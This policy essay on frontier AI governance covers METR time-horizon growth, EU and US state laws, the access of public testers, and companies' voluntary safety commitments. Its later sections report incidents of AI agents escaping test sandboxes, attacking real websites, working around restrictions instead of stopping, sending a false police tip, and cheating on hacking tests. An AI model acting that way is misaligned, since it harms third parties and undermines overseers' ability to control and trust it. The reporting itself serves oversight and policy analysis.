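Soon after that, the tasks became too easy to measure the models reliably. In January the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. Within two months, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecasts much too conservative. METR's estimate had a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because the model could already do nearly everything in the test. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

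METR therefore built a harder set of tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

The horizons of one hour in March 2025 and 27 hours in November 2026 were measured on different tasks, so they don't form a single trend. Going from 1 to 27 hours in 20 months takes about 4.8 doublings, or one every 4.2 months, whereas doubling every 3.6 months would have produced a horizon of 47 hours. The choice of tasks can change the estimates substantially. When METR revised its older set in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and one version of GPT-4's fell by 57%, although neither model had changed.

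How long the tasks take people is also uncertain. METR timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in its January set and estimated the others. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human times in the November set are estimates too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for such errors. It found that the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The rate of growth is therefore a safer basis for measuring the governance gap than any single horizon.

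### How much models change while a law is on its way

If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) in the *T* months between when lawmakers settle a rule and when an authority can enforce it. For a rule that takes 24 months, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon doubles about 6.7 times. Officials would begin enforcing the rule against models with horizons roughly 100 times as long as those available when lawmakers settled the rule.

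The result depends heavily on the doubling time, *d*. METR's January analysis gave a doubling time of 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Over 24 months, these produce growth of about 13, 48 and 300 times respectively. A hundredfold is a reasonable but rough middle figure.

Equal multiples also need not be equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the relationship between task length and difficulty was close to a straight line, so this affects comparisons with GPT-4 more than comparisons among recent models.

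A more basic objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own research. He found that, at an 80% success rate, estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's real-world horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the real-world figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. These aren't directly comparable with METR's 27 hours, which is a 50% horizon, because a model's 80% horizon is always shorter. But Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world horizon had grown much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If he is right, models change by much less than a hundredfold in 24 months, at least for messy research work.

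METR found a similar weakness in its own tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Still, the best models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

How much this should reassure a regulator depends on the danger. Hacking skill may follow the fast trend more closely than research judgment does, because breaking into a computer system has a checkable result and METR's tasks include cybersecurity. But a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, which is a poor guide to harm, so a hundredfold longer horizon does not make a model a hundred times as dangerous. A model might give dangerous advice about a pathogen in one short answer, while a 27-hour programming job may be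 harmless. The damage also depends on a model's safeguards, who can use it, and whether it does what its operators want.

How quickly a rule goes out of date depends on what it requires as well as on how fast AI improves. Some rules age quickly, such as the training-compute thresholds that Ansari criticizes. A rule that requires companies to report serious accidents might work just as well after ten doublings in AI capability.

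### The rules by date

When seven companies signed the White House pledges in July 2023, neither the EU nor any US state had a law in force that dealt specifically with frontier models. The main measures since then have had very different histories:

| Measure | Proposed | In force | Enforceable | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | April 2021; rules for these models added later | August 2024; duties from August 2025 | 2 August 2026 | The Commission can investigate and fine; older models have until August 2027 |
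| EU AI Act: high-risk uses | April 2021 | August 2024 | December 2027 and August 2028 | EU lawmakers have postponed the main duties |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models | First draft in November 2024 | July 2025 | Voluntary | Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 | In effect |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Registration of developers is open |
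| President Biden's AI order | No legislative stage | October 2023 | Reporting duties from January 2024 | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| President Trump's order replacing Biden's policy | No legislative stage | January 2025 | Binds federal agencies | Told agencies to undo policies made under Biden's order |
| President Trump's order against state AI laws | No legislative stage | December 2025 | Binds federal agencies | State laws are going ahead |

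The EU's powers are the strongest. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the European Commission can now demand documents, access a model to evaluate it, and order a company to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these among the most far-reaching powers that any government has claimed over frontier AI, and notes that outside evaluators commissioned by the office can access source code. The Commission can also punish a company for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

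The EU AI Act shows why the date on a law can mislead. Negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, when the latest version of GPT-4 had a horizon of less than four minutes, and it entered into force in August 2024. Companies had to meet the duties for new general-purpose models from August 2025, but Soares (2026) points out in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone under them for another year. Enforcement therefore began exactly 24 months after the Act entered into force, the same period used in the hundredfold calculation.

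Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice for the Commission. It explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did in July 2025, must still obey the Act and show the Commission by other means that it complies.

American states have sometimes moved faster. California's SB 53 took effect three months after Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, which is less time than horizons take to double at November's rate. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, and it takes effect just over a year later. At the same rate, horizons will grow about elevenfold between the signing and that date.

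Writing the rule accounted for little of New York's delay. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, because she thought it put broad duties on developers "without adequate specificity". According to AI Law Wiki, a senator introduced the amendments on 8 January 2026, the Senate passed them 58 to 1 that month, and Hochul signed them on 27 March. That took eleven weeks, also less than one doubling, leaving nine months before the law took effect.

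The state needed some of that time to set up enforcement. The new office, which is part of the Department of Financial Services, had one full-time employee in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). It opened registration for developers in November. On 17 November the state's attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

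The federal government has moved in the opposite direction. Biden's order used a Cold War law on defense production to make developers report on the training and safety testing of their largest models. Trump ended the order after 15 months, and Congress had not put the reporting duty into a statute. In December 2025, Trump issued an order targeting state AI laws. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* lists several ways the order suggests challenging these laws, including arguing that they interfere with interstate commerce or violate free speech. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and New York signed its law, amended it and began registering companies after Trump issued the order.

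Federal interventions delayed Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in 2026. An account of the governance gap should include these interventions even though they aren't statutes, but counting them as rules would overstate how much of the frontier the law covers.

### When law copies voluntary practice

Much of what the new laws require already existed as company policy. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. By May 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published comparable documents describing which dangers they would test for and what they would do if a model crossed a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum made publishing such guidelines a condition of membership.

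California then required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's law imposes the same duty, which the law firm Davis Polk summarizes as a duty to "implement, publish, and adhere to" a framework. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as common to the California, New York and Illinois laws. The safety part of the EU's Code of Practice also asks signatories to write a framework and keep it up to date.

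Legislators had good reasons to copy what the leading companies were already doing. Those companies already met the requirement, so they could hardly call it impossible. Nobody had to decide in advance which tests would matter, which answers part of Amodei's worry about fixed lists of requirements. The law also goes out of date more slowly, because a company can update its framework as its models improve, without waiting for the legislature.

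Turning a voluntary practice into a duty has three effects that another pledge would not have. The duty covers companies that never joined the Forum, if they are large enough. It prevents a developer from abandoning its framework altogether when a rival gets ahead. It also lets the state fine a developer for departing from its own published rules, without having to prove that the developer deceived customers.

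The company still writes those rules, however. California allows a developer to change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer could therefore weaken its promises and still comply with the law by following the weaker version. Public criticism might discourage such a change, but no official would have to approve it. Critics see the same weakness in letting the founders of a private body define what counts as safe, although under California's law each company sets its own standard.

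The fines may also be too small to change a large company's behavior. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum is 3% of annual revenue, or $1.2 billion for a developer with $40 billion in revenue. Only the EU's maximum exceeds the $250 million needed for deterrence in the earlier FINRA example.

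Smaller developers are exempt from many of the duties. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that New York's legislators agreed to replace a threshold based on the cost of computing power with one of $500 million in annual revenue. This greatly reduces the fixed costs that could have kept newcomers out, but a company with modest revenue could also build a dangerous model and avoid the law's heaviest obligations.

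A stopgap can end when lawmakers copy voluntary practice into law, and some of the 2023 White House pledges now have fairly clear legal successors. Companies promised, for example, to label AI-generated sound and images. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required providers of new systems to mark such material so that software can detect it, and Wilson Sonsini gives 2 December as the deadline for systems already on the market. The promises to test models for dangerous abilities and protect their weights also have counterparts in the EU's duties for the most powerful models.

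Other pledges have no legal replacement. The European and state laws require developers to report to the authorities but not to tell their rivals about a new jailbreak, so the Forum's information-sharing agreement remains the main arrangement of its kind. Legislation can replace private coordination one function at a time, and private coordination may continue indefinitely for the functions that legislators leave alone.

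### On paper, in force and inside the companies

The gap between AI capability and formal rules has narrowed since 2023, if only because neither the EU nor any US state had a frontier-specific law then. The EU and three US states now have laws covering many of the companies at the frontier, but the state laws mostly require disclosure. A developer that publishes a framework, follows it and reports its accidents can release a very capable model without passing any test set by the state. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new state office can write further rules, so New York could require more without passing another law.

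The record for enforceable rules is worse, because for most of the period capability grew while authorities had almost nothing to enforce. Biden's reporting duties lasted about a year, and no comparable American duty replaced them until California's law took effect in January 2026. The EU gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. The gap probably stopped widening that year, at least for large developers that sell to Europeans, because an authority can now act against a new model without waiting for new legislation. But the EU, which has the strongest powers, is on a different continent from the companies it most needs to supervise, and Wilson Sonsini reports that its AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues". New York cannot impose fines until January, and according to Chip Dispatch, Illinois's law takes effect in 2027.

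Incident reporting is the only area where legal deadlines are already far shorter than the time AI capabilities take to double. New York requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours. California normally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But an early report does little to reduce a danger if the authority needs a new law before it can respond.

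Models that companies use internally before release are the hardest to cover. METR's time horizons describe public models, so they leave out unreleased ones. Such models matter more as AI does more of the work of building its successors. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) describes METR's finding that the scores of Anthropic's models had been improving nearly twice as fast as before. METR thought that AI had probably caused much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR's broader estimate of the acceleration ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times.

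If the doubling time halved again, from 3.6 months to 1.8, a rule that takes 24 months to make would span about 13 doublings, and growth over that period would rise from a hundredfold to ten-thousandfold. A legislature working at its present speed would then fall much further behind. This is an illustration, not a forecast, since researchers may run short of computing power or easy improvements.

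EU law only partly covers this stage. Its duties for general-purpose models apply mainly to those that a company places on the European market. The Act exempts much research and testing before that point, and its preamble excludes models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others. The Next Web reports that the Commission can demand to evaluate a model before its release in Europe, but this power would help less with a model that a developer keeps for its own research than with one it plans to release.

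California's SB 53 goes further on this point. It requires a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. At November's rate, a quarterly schedule means a little more than one summary per doubling. But the company writes the summaries, they are confidential, and the office has no power to stop a model's internal use. Embedded evaluators can see more than the summaries contain, but at present they need the company's permission to work there.

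## Whether public bodies can learn what the developers know

A public authority can take over from private coordination only if it understands frontier models well enough to regulate them. Developers are ahead of authorities in four areas: access to the models, skilled staff, computing power for testing, and knowledge of how companies train, monitor and use their models internally. Authorities can catch up in one area without catching up in the others. The European Commission has a legal right to examine models, for example, whereas British testers have published dozens of studies without any such right.

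### Three public bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models, often before release, and publishes many of its results. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute.

CAISI, the testing office in the US Commerce Department, has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The latest change probably follows from an instruction reported on 30 September in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (Morales, 2026). The 2025 change mattered more because it removed "safety" from the name.

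The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only one of the three that enforces a law. The EU, Britain and the United States share methods through a ten-member network. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first guide to good testing practice in July.

### Access by law and access by permission

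AISI cannot make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI relies on the labs' goodwill and that only legislation could change that.

In September 2026 the US government showed how easily AISI could lose this access. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted American systems to be secure before partners saw the models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had declined twice in a month to submit a model to AISI.

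The administration dropped the request 17 days after it became public. American developers can again give AISI early access without going against the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), but they are not required to.

CAISI's access also depends on agreements, and on 5 May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release. Developers may supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testers can learn little about how well a model could carry out a cyberattack if it refuses to help with one. MeriTalk reported that the new agreements built on those CAISI had announced with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and had since renegotiated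 to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Meta was not among the five companies.

No statute requires those companies to take part, but leaving might hurt them. In July 2026 the administration began dictating which companies and other organizations could use the newest frontier models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. Still, a developer that needs official goodwill to reach its customers would hesitate to shut out the government's testers. This pressure could disappear with a change of president or policy, whereas a legal right to test would remain.

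| Body | What it can examine | Basis | Who can end the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | New models, often before release | Voluntary partnerships | The developer, as happened after the White House's request |
| CAISI | Models before and after release, sometimes without safeguards | Agreements with five developers | The developer, at some political cost |
| EU AI Office | Models and documents that the AI Act covers | Law | EU lawmakers or courts |

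Testers need no permission to examine open-weight models. AISI found that two recent Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Even if every leading lab stopped cooperating, public testers could therefore study models roughly as capable as the best of half a year ago, at least in cybersecurity. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, they would be one or two doublings behind. They would still know nothing about the safeguards on the newest closed models, and the delay would grow if open-weight developers fell further behind or stopped releasing their models.

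### Staff and computing power

AISI has shown that a government can hire people who understand frontier models. Its technical team had more than 30 people by May 2024, six months after the institute opened. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that it has since recruited top technical talent despite paying less than private companies, and that its pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. Several other national institutes, along with independent evaluators in the United States and elsewhere, use its testing software, Inspect.

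The institute's published work covers most of the leading developers. In 2024 it tested both an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, working with its American counterpart. In 2025 it examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 for signs of misalignment. In 2026 it tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. That September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. With this record, the institute could judge many of the rules a private body might propose.

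CAISI's position is less secure. It has lost directors quickly, and in October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters, citing The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move might give testers more influence over decisions, but it would take experienced people out of the office that does the testing. CAISI can still do useful work, such as its joint finding with AISI in July that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models at hacking.

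The EU AI Office can commission outside evaluators instead of employing every specialist itself, but it would still need enough in-house expertise to choose the right tests and recognize a misleading answer.

Computing power limits what even skilled testers can find. Standard tests cap how much computation an AI agent may use, and AISI found that raising the cap changes how capable a model appears and how fast frontier models seem to improve. A tester with a small budget may therefore underestimate how dangerous a model would be in the hands of a well-funded attacker.

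Rare behavior is expensive to find as well. In the summer of 2026, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models with access to the open internet. In 10 of those runs, or about 8%, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Suppose that each run has the same independent chance *p* of showing such behavior. The chance that *n* runs all miss it is then:

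(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 8.2%, a tester who ran the challenge once would miss the behavior 92% of the time, and cutting that risk to 5% would take about 35 runs. If the behavior appeared only once in a thousand runs, it would take about 3,000. These figures are rough because the models in AISI's challenge probably did not all behave alike, but they show why a few days of access before a release may not be enough.

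AISI also needs people or reliable software to check the transcripts of its tests. It found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability, so a score alone cannot show whether a model has the skill it seems to have. More computing power would produce more transcripts to check.

### What happens inside a company

Testing a finished model reveals little about a developer's internal practices, such as whether its monitors catch misbehaving agents or what happens when an employee reports a problem. AISI has seen some of these practices by invitation. In July 2026 it described early lessons from trying to get past frontier AI companies' internal monitors. This is close to what embedded evaluators do, although AISI is a public body.

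In October, AISI acknowledged in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems, and that risks were now emerging earlier, during development itself. If so, a test just before release comes too late for some of the dangers it is meant to catch. AISI, one of the best-informed public bodies in the field, said it would work with developers on better practices, which could later inform formal technical standards, but that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

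Companies also have records on a scale that no outside tester can reproduce. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that the company searched that many transcripts to find four models that had reached the open internet during tests. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it real access. One model uploaded a malicious software package, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. A regulator could hardly have found these cases through its own tests, because the error was in the test setup as well as the models. It would have needed the transcripts, or the power to make Anthropic search them.

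### The cryptography findings

Public authorities learned of one major discovery before the public did, because the companies told them. In a joint statement published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said that recent tests of their unreleased models had led each company, independently, to mathematical flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. The newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, do not have these flaws. Both companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

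The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They say they reported the weaknesses promptly, but without the dates outsiders can't check how long they took.

Most people learned about the findings from confusing official warnings three days earlier. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called for faster upgrades to encryption, citing private disclosures from AI companies. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the NSA described a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The same day, it joined two other federal bodies in saying there was no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports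 that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the danger was, and that cryptocurrency prices plunged.

Britain depends on the same cryptography as the United States but had to rely on Washington to tell it about the weaknesses, much as AISI had relied on Washington that autumn to let it see new models. After an American briefing, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Like the Americans, the agency saw no immediate threat.

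The British confirmation also shows that a public body can catch up quickly when it already has the right experts. Officials had not found the weakness themselves, but governments have employed cryptographers for decades, and a specialist can check a mathematical weakness without the model that found it. Verifying a claim about a model's honesty or self-control is harder, because a public body needs the model itself and many test runs, and the science of evaluation is still unsettled.

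This episode supports Tews, who wants companies to have standing channels for reporting findings to government evaluators as they arise. She prefers this continuous contact to formal reporting cycles, and informal contact seems to have worked here. But the companies had unusually good reasons to report. Their own systems relied on the vulnerable cryptography, the discovery showed off their models' abilities, and reporting it exposed no mistake of theirs. They could also choose which officials to tell first, although the government then had a say in what the public heard.

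### A false tip to the police

Companies have weaker reasons to report their own failures quickly. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

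In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and the tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". The police had already received the tip, but only Anthropic had the records that could connect it to one of the company's models.

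At least part of the delay passed before Anthropic itself noticed what Claude had done. A law requiring prompt reporting would not have shortened that part, because a company can report only what it has detected. A false tip that harmed nobody might also be too minor for laws written with serious accidents in mind. A regulator would have to require better monitoring or inspect developers' monitoring to find such cases sooner.

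AISI handled its own incident that summer much faster. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems, which came from the 10 runs in which agents had acted against real people and organizations. The institute contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it and published an account a week later. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, since unusual data transfers are easier to notice than a single message typed into a web form. But AISI's response shows that an organization can publicly describe an embarrassing failure within days, before it has finished investigating.

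The incident also led AISI to pause its highest-risk cyber tests while it tightened controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs its tests. It could resume most testing only around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then the White House had asked the labs to hold back their new models. For more than two months, AISI therefore lacked either its riskiest tests or assured early access to the leading American models, and for a few days it lacked both. A public tester needs secure facilities as well as permission, and building them takes some staff away from testing.

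### The European Commission's questions

The European Commission has begun to ask AI companies for information they did not volunteer. Anthropic and OpenAI had each disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, 2026). On 4 December, Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

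The Commission chooses the questions in such an inquiry, and it can fine a company that refuses to answer. In the cryptography case, the companies decided what to report to officials. In Philadelphia, the police learned nothing useful until Anthropic had found the problem and contacted them. An investigation could also obtain the same kind of evidence from two rivals, which would help the AI Office judge whether one company's precautions were unusually weak.

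Even so, the Commission seems to have started asking only after the companies had disclosed the break-ins. A legal right to information is of limited use to an authority that does not know there is anything to ask about. Developers may also disclose less if doing so leads to an investigation. The EU could reduce that problem by making disclosure compulsory.

The companies may also dispute whether the law covers the information the Commission most wants. The Next Web reported that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption applies to this kind of testing. If they are right, the AI Office could demand evidence about a model on sale in Europe but not about the experiments in which agents escaped. Like AISI and CAISI, it would depend on what the companies chose to share about those experiments.

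## Whether companies keep voluntary commitments

The European Commission can fine a developer that refuses to answer its questions, but nobody could fine a company for ignoring the White House pledges of July 2023. Those pledges are therefore a fair test of whether developers keep promises when only their word binds them. Private coordination can restrain developers if they keep such promises even when doing so hurts them, but it needs a public backstop if they keep only the convenient ones.

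### Scoring the 2023 pledges

By the end of 2024, 16 companies had signed the White House voluntary commitments, the last being Apple in July. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies.

The pledges contain no criteria for success, so the researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a phrase quoted from the text. A company earned a point only if its own published material showed that it had done what the phrase described. Press reports, leaks and outside analyses did not count. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

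The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The scores for individual promises are more revealing:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 of 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 |
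| Share information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Share information with governments | 2 of 16 |
| Red-team models for every risk on the list | 2 of 16 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 of 16 |
| Run a program to detect insider threats | 1 of 16 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | None |

Companies did best where they had other reasons to act. Wang and colleagues point out that publishing what a model can do helps to sell it. Joining a forum was easy, and all 16 companies earned that point through a single government consortium. Only seven belonged to a forum that demonstrably shared information about risks, and most of those qualified through the Frontier Model Forum.

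Of the eight commitments, companies averaged highest on watermarking and other ways of labeling AI content, at 92%. Half the companies passed automatically because they made no AI audio or images. The other eight still averaged 84%, and most of them helped run the industry coalition that writes the labeling standard.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but its company scores support the lower figure. Eleven companies met none of the three indicators, three met two, and the remaining two can have met only one each, which makes 8 points out of 48, or about 17%. Companies also scored badly, at 34%, on offering rewards to outsiders who report flaws. That is harder to excuse, because a reward program works only if people know about it.

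The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for everyone else. This does not show that membership made them more careful. The Forum admits only companies that publish safety guidelines, and companies got credit in the study for publishing. The members are also some of the largest companies in the sample and can afford staff to write such documents.

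### What a disclosure score misses

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company kept its commitment, so the company may still have kept it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights.

A point can also be misleading, because Wang and colleagues gave a company credit for any step in the right direction, even if it was also doing something counterproductive. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues thought the commitments' wording was too vague to support a stricter rule.

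The study also does not show whether the pledges changed anything. A company that was already red-teaming its models in June 2023 got the same credit as one that started because of its pledge. The researchers recommend that companies report, six months after making a commitment, what they have done and which of those actions they would not have taken without it.

The most serious limit is that a company's published practices reveal little about how well it carries them out. OpenAI had the best score in the study, yet in September 2026 The New York Times reported that it had ignored security concerns that staff raised about its models months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, writes that company emails seen by the newspaper showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without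 adequate security checks. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, add that OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024, so these events do not contradict their scores. But the same checklist would probably have missed the problem even if applied in June 2026.

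The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had a panel of experts grade eight developers for the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, using public documents and survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five some form of D. No company got higher than a D for its plans to control AI much more capable than people. Expert graders can judge whether a policy is weak, while a checklist records only whether it exists. But they still rely on what the companies tell them, and their grades reflect their own views about which risks matter most.

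Companies can also disclose less over time. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual academic ranking, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The researchers changed the questions between the two editions, so the drop exaggerates the trend. The result is still worrying for a system of governance in which outsiders rely mostly on what companies choose to publish.

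### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

The promises in the companies' own safety frameworks are more specific than the White House pledges. For example, they cover which safeguards a model needs once it has a dangerous ability. Leading developers have made some of these promises conditional on what their rivals do.

OpenAI added such a condition to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In its framework, revised in February 2025, Google DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry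 and wrote that its decision to adopt them might depend on whether others did.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already contained an exception. If a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protections, Anthropic wrote, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". The company reasoned that this would add little risk because the world would already be exposed to the danger. If it used the exception, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

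In February 2026, Anthropic went further and dropped the promise to hold back more capable models until the required safeguards were ready. Version 3 of the policy separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promised regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

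This reasoning fits the earlier payoff table, in which a company that waits alone does worst. Stating a promise's conditions in advance may also be more honest. But the company that wants to be released from its promise also decides whether the conditions have been met.

If several developers have such clauses, one careless company can lower everyone's standards. Suppose developers A and B have safeguards worth 10 and 9 on some scale, and C releases a dangerous model with safeguards worth 3. A and B could both drop to 4 and still satisfy a rule like OpenAI's, which requires a developer's safeguards to stay more protective than the rival's. OpenAI's other conditions might prevent it from dropping from 10 to 4, since that could meaningfully increase the overall risk, but OpenAI itself would make that judgment.

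Companies can also weaken a commitment just before they have to meet it. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stricter level of protection to Claude Opus 4 before establishing that the model needed it. The company accepted this burden because of its own policy, and so kept its commitment. About a week earlier, however, it had made the commitment easier to keep by narrowing the security standard for that level so that it no longer covered some insiders with access to the weights.

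California's law lets developers revise their frameworks as long as they publish their reasons, so it would allow a company to openly relax its policy because a rival had moved ahead.

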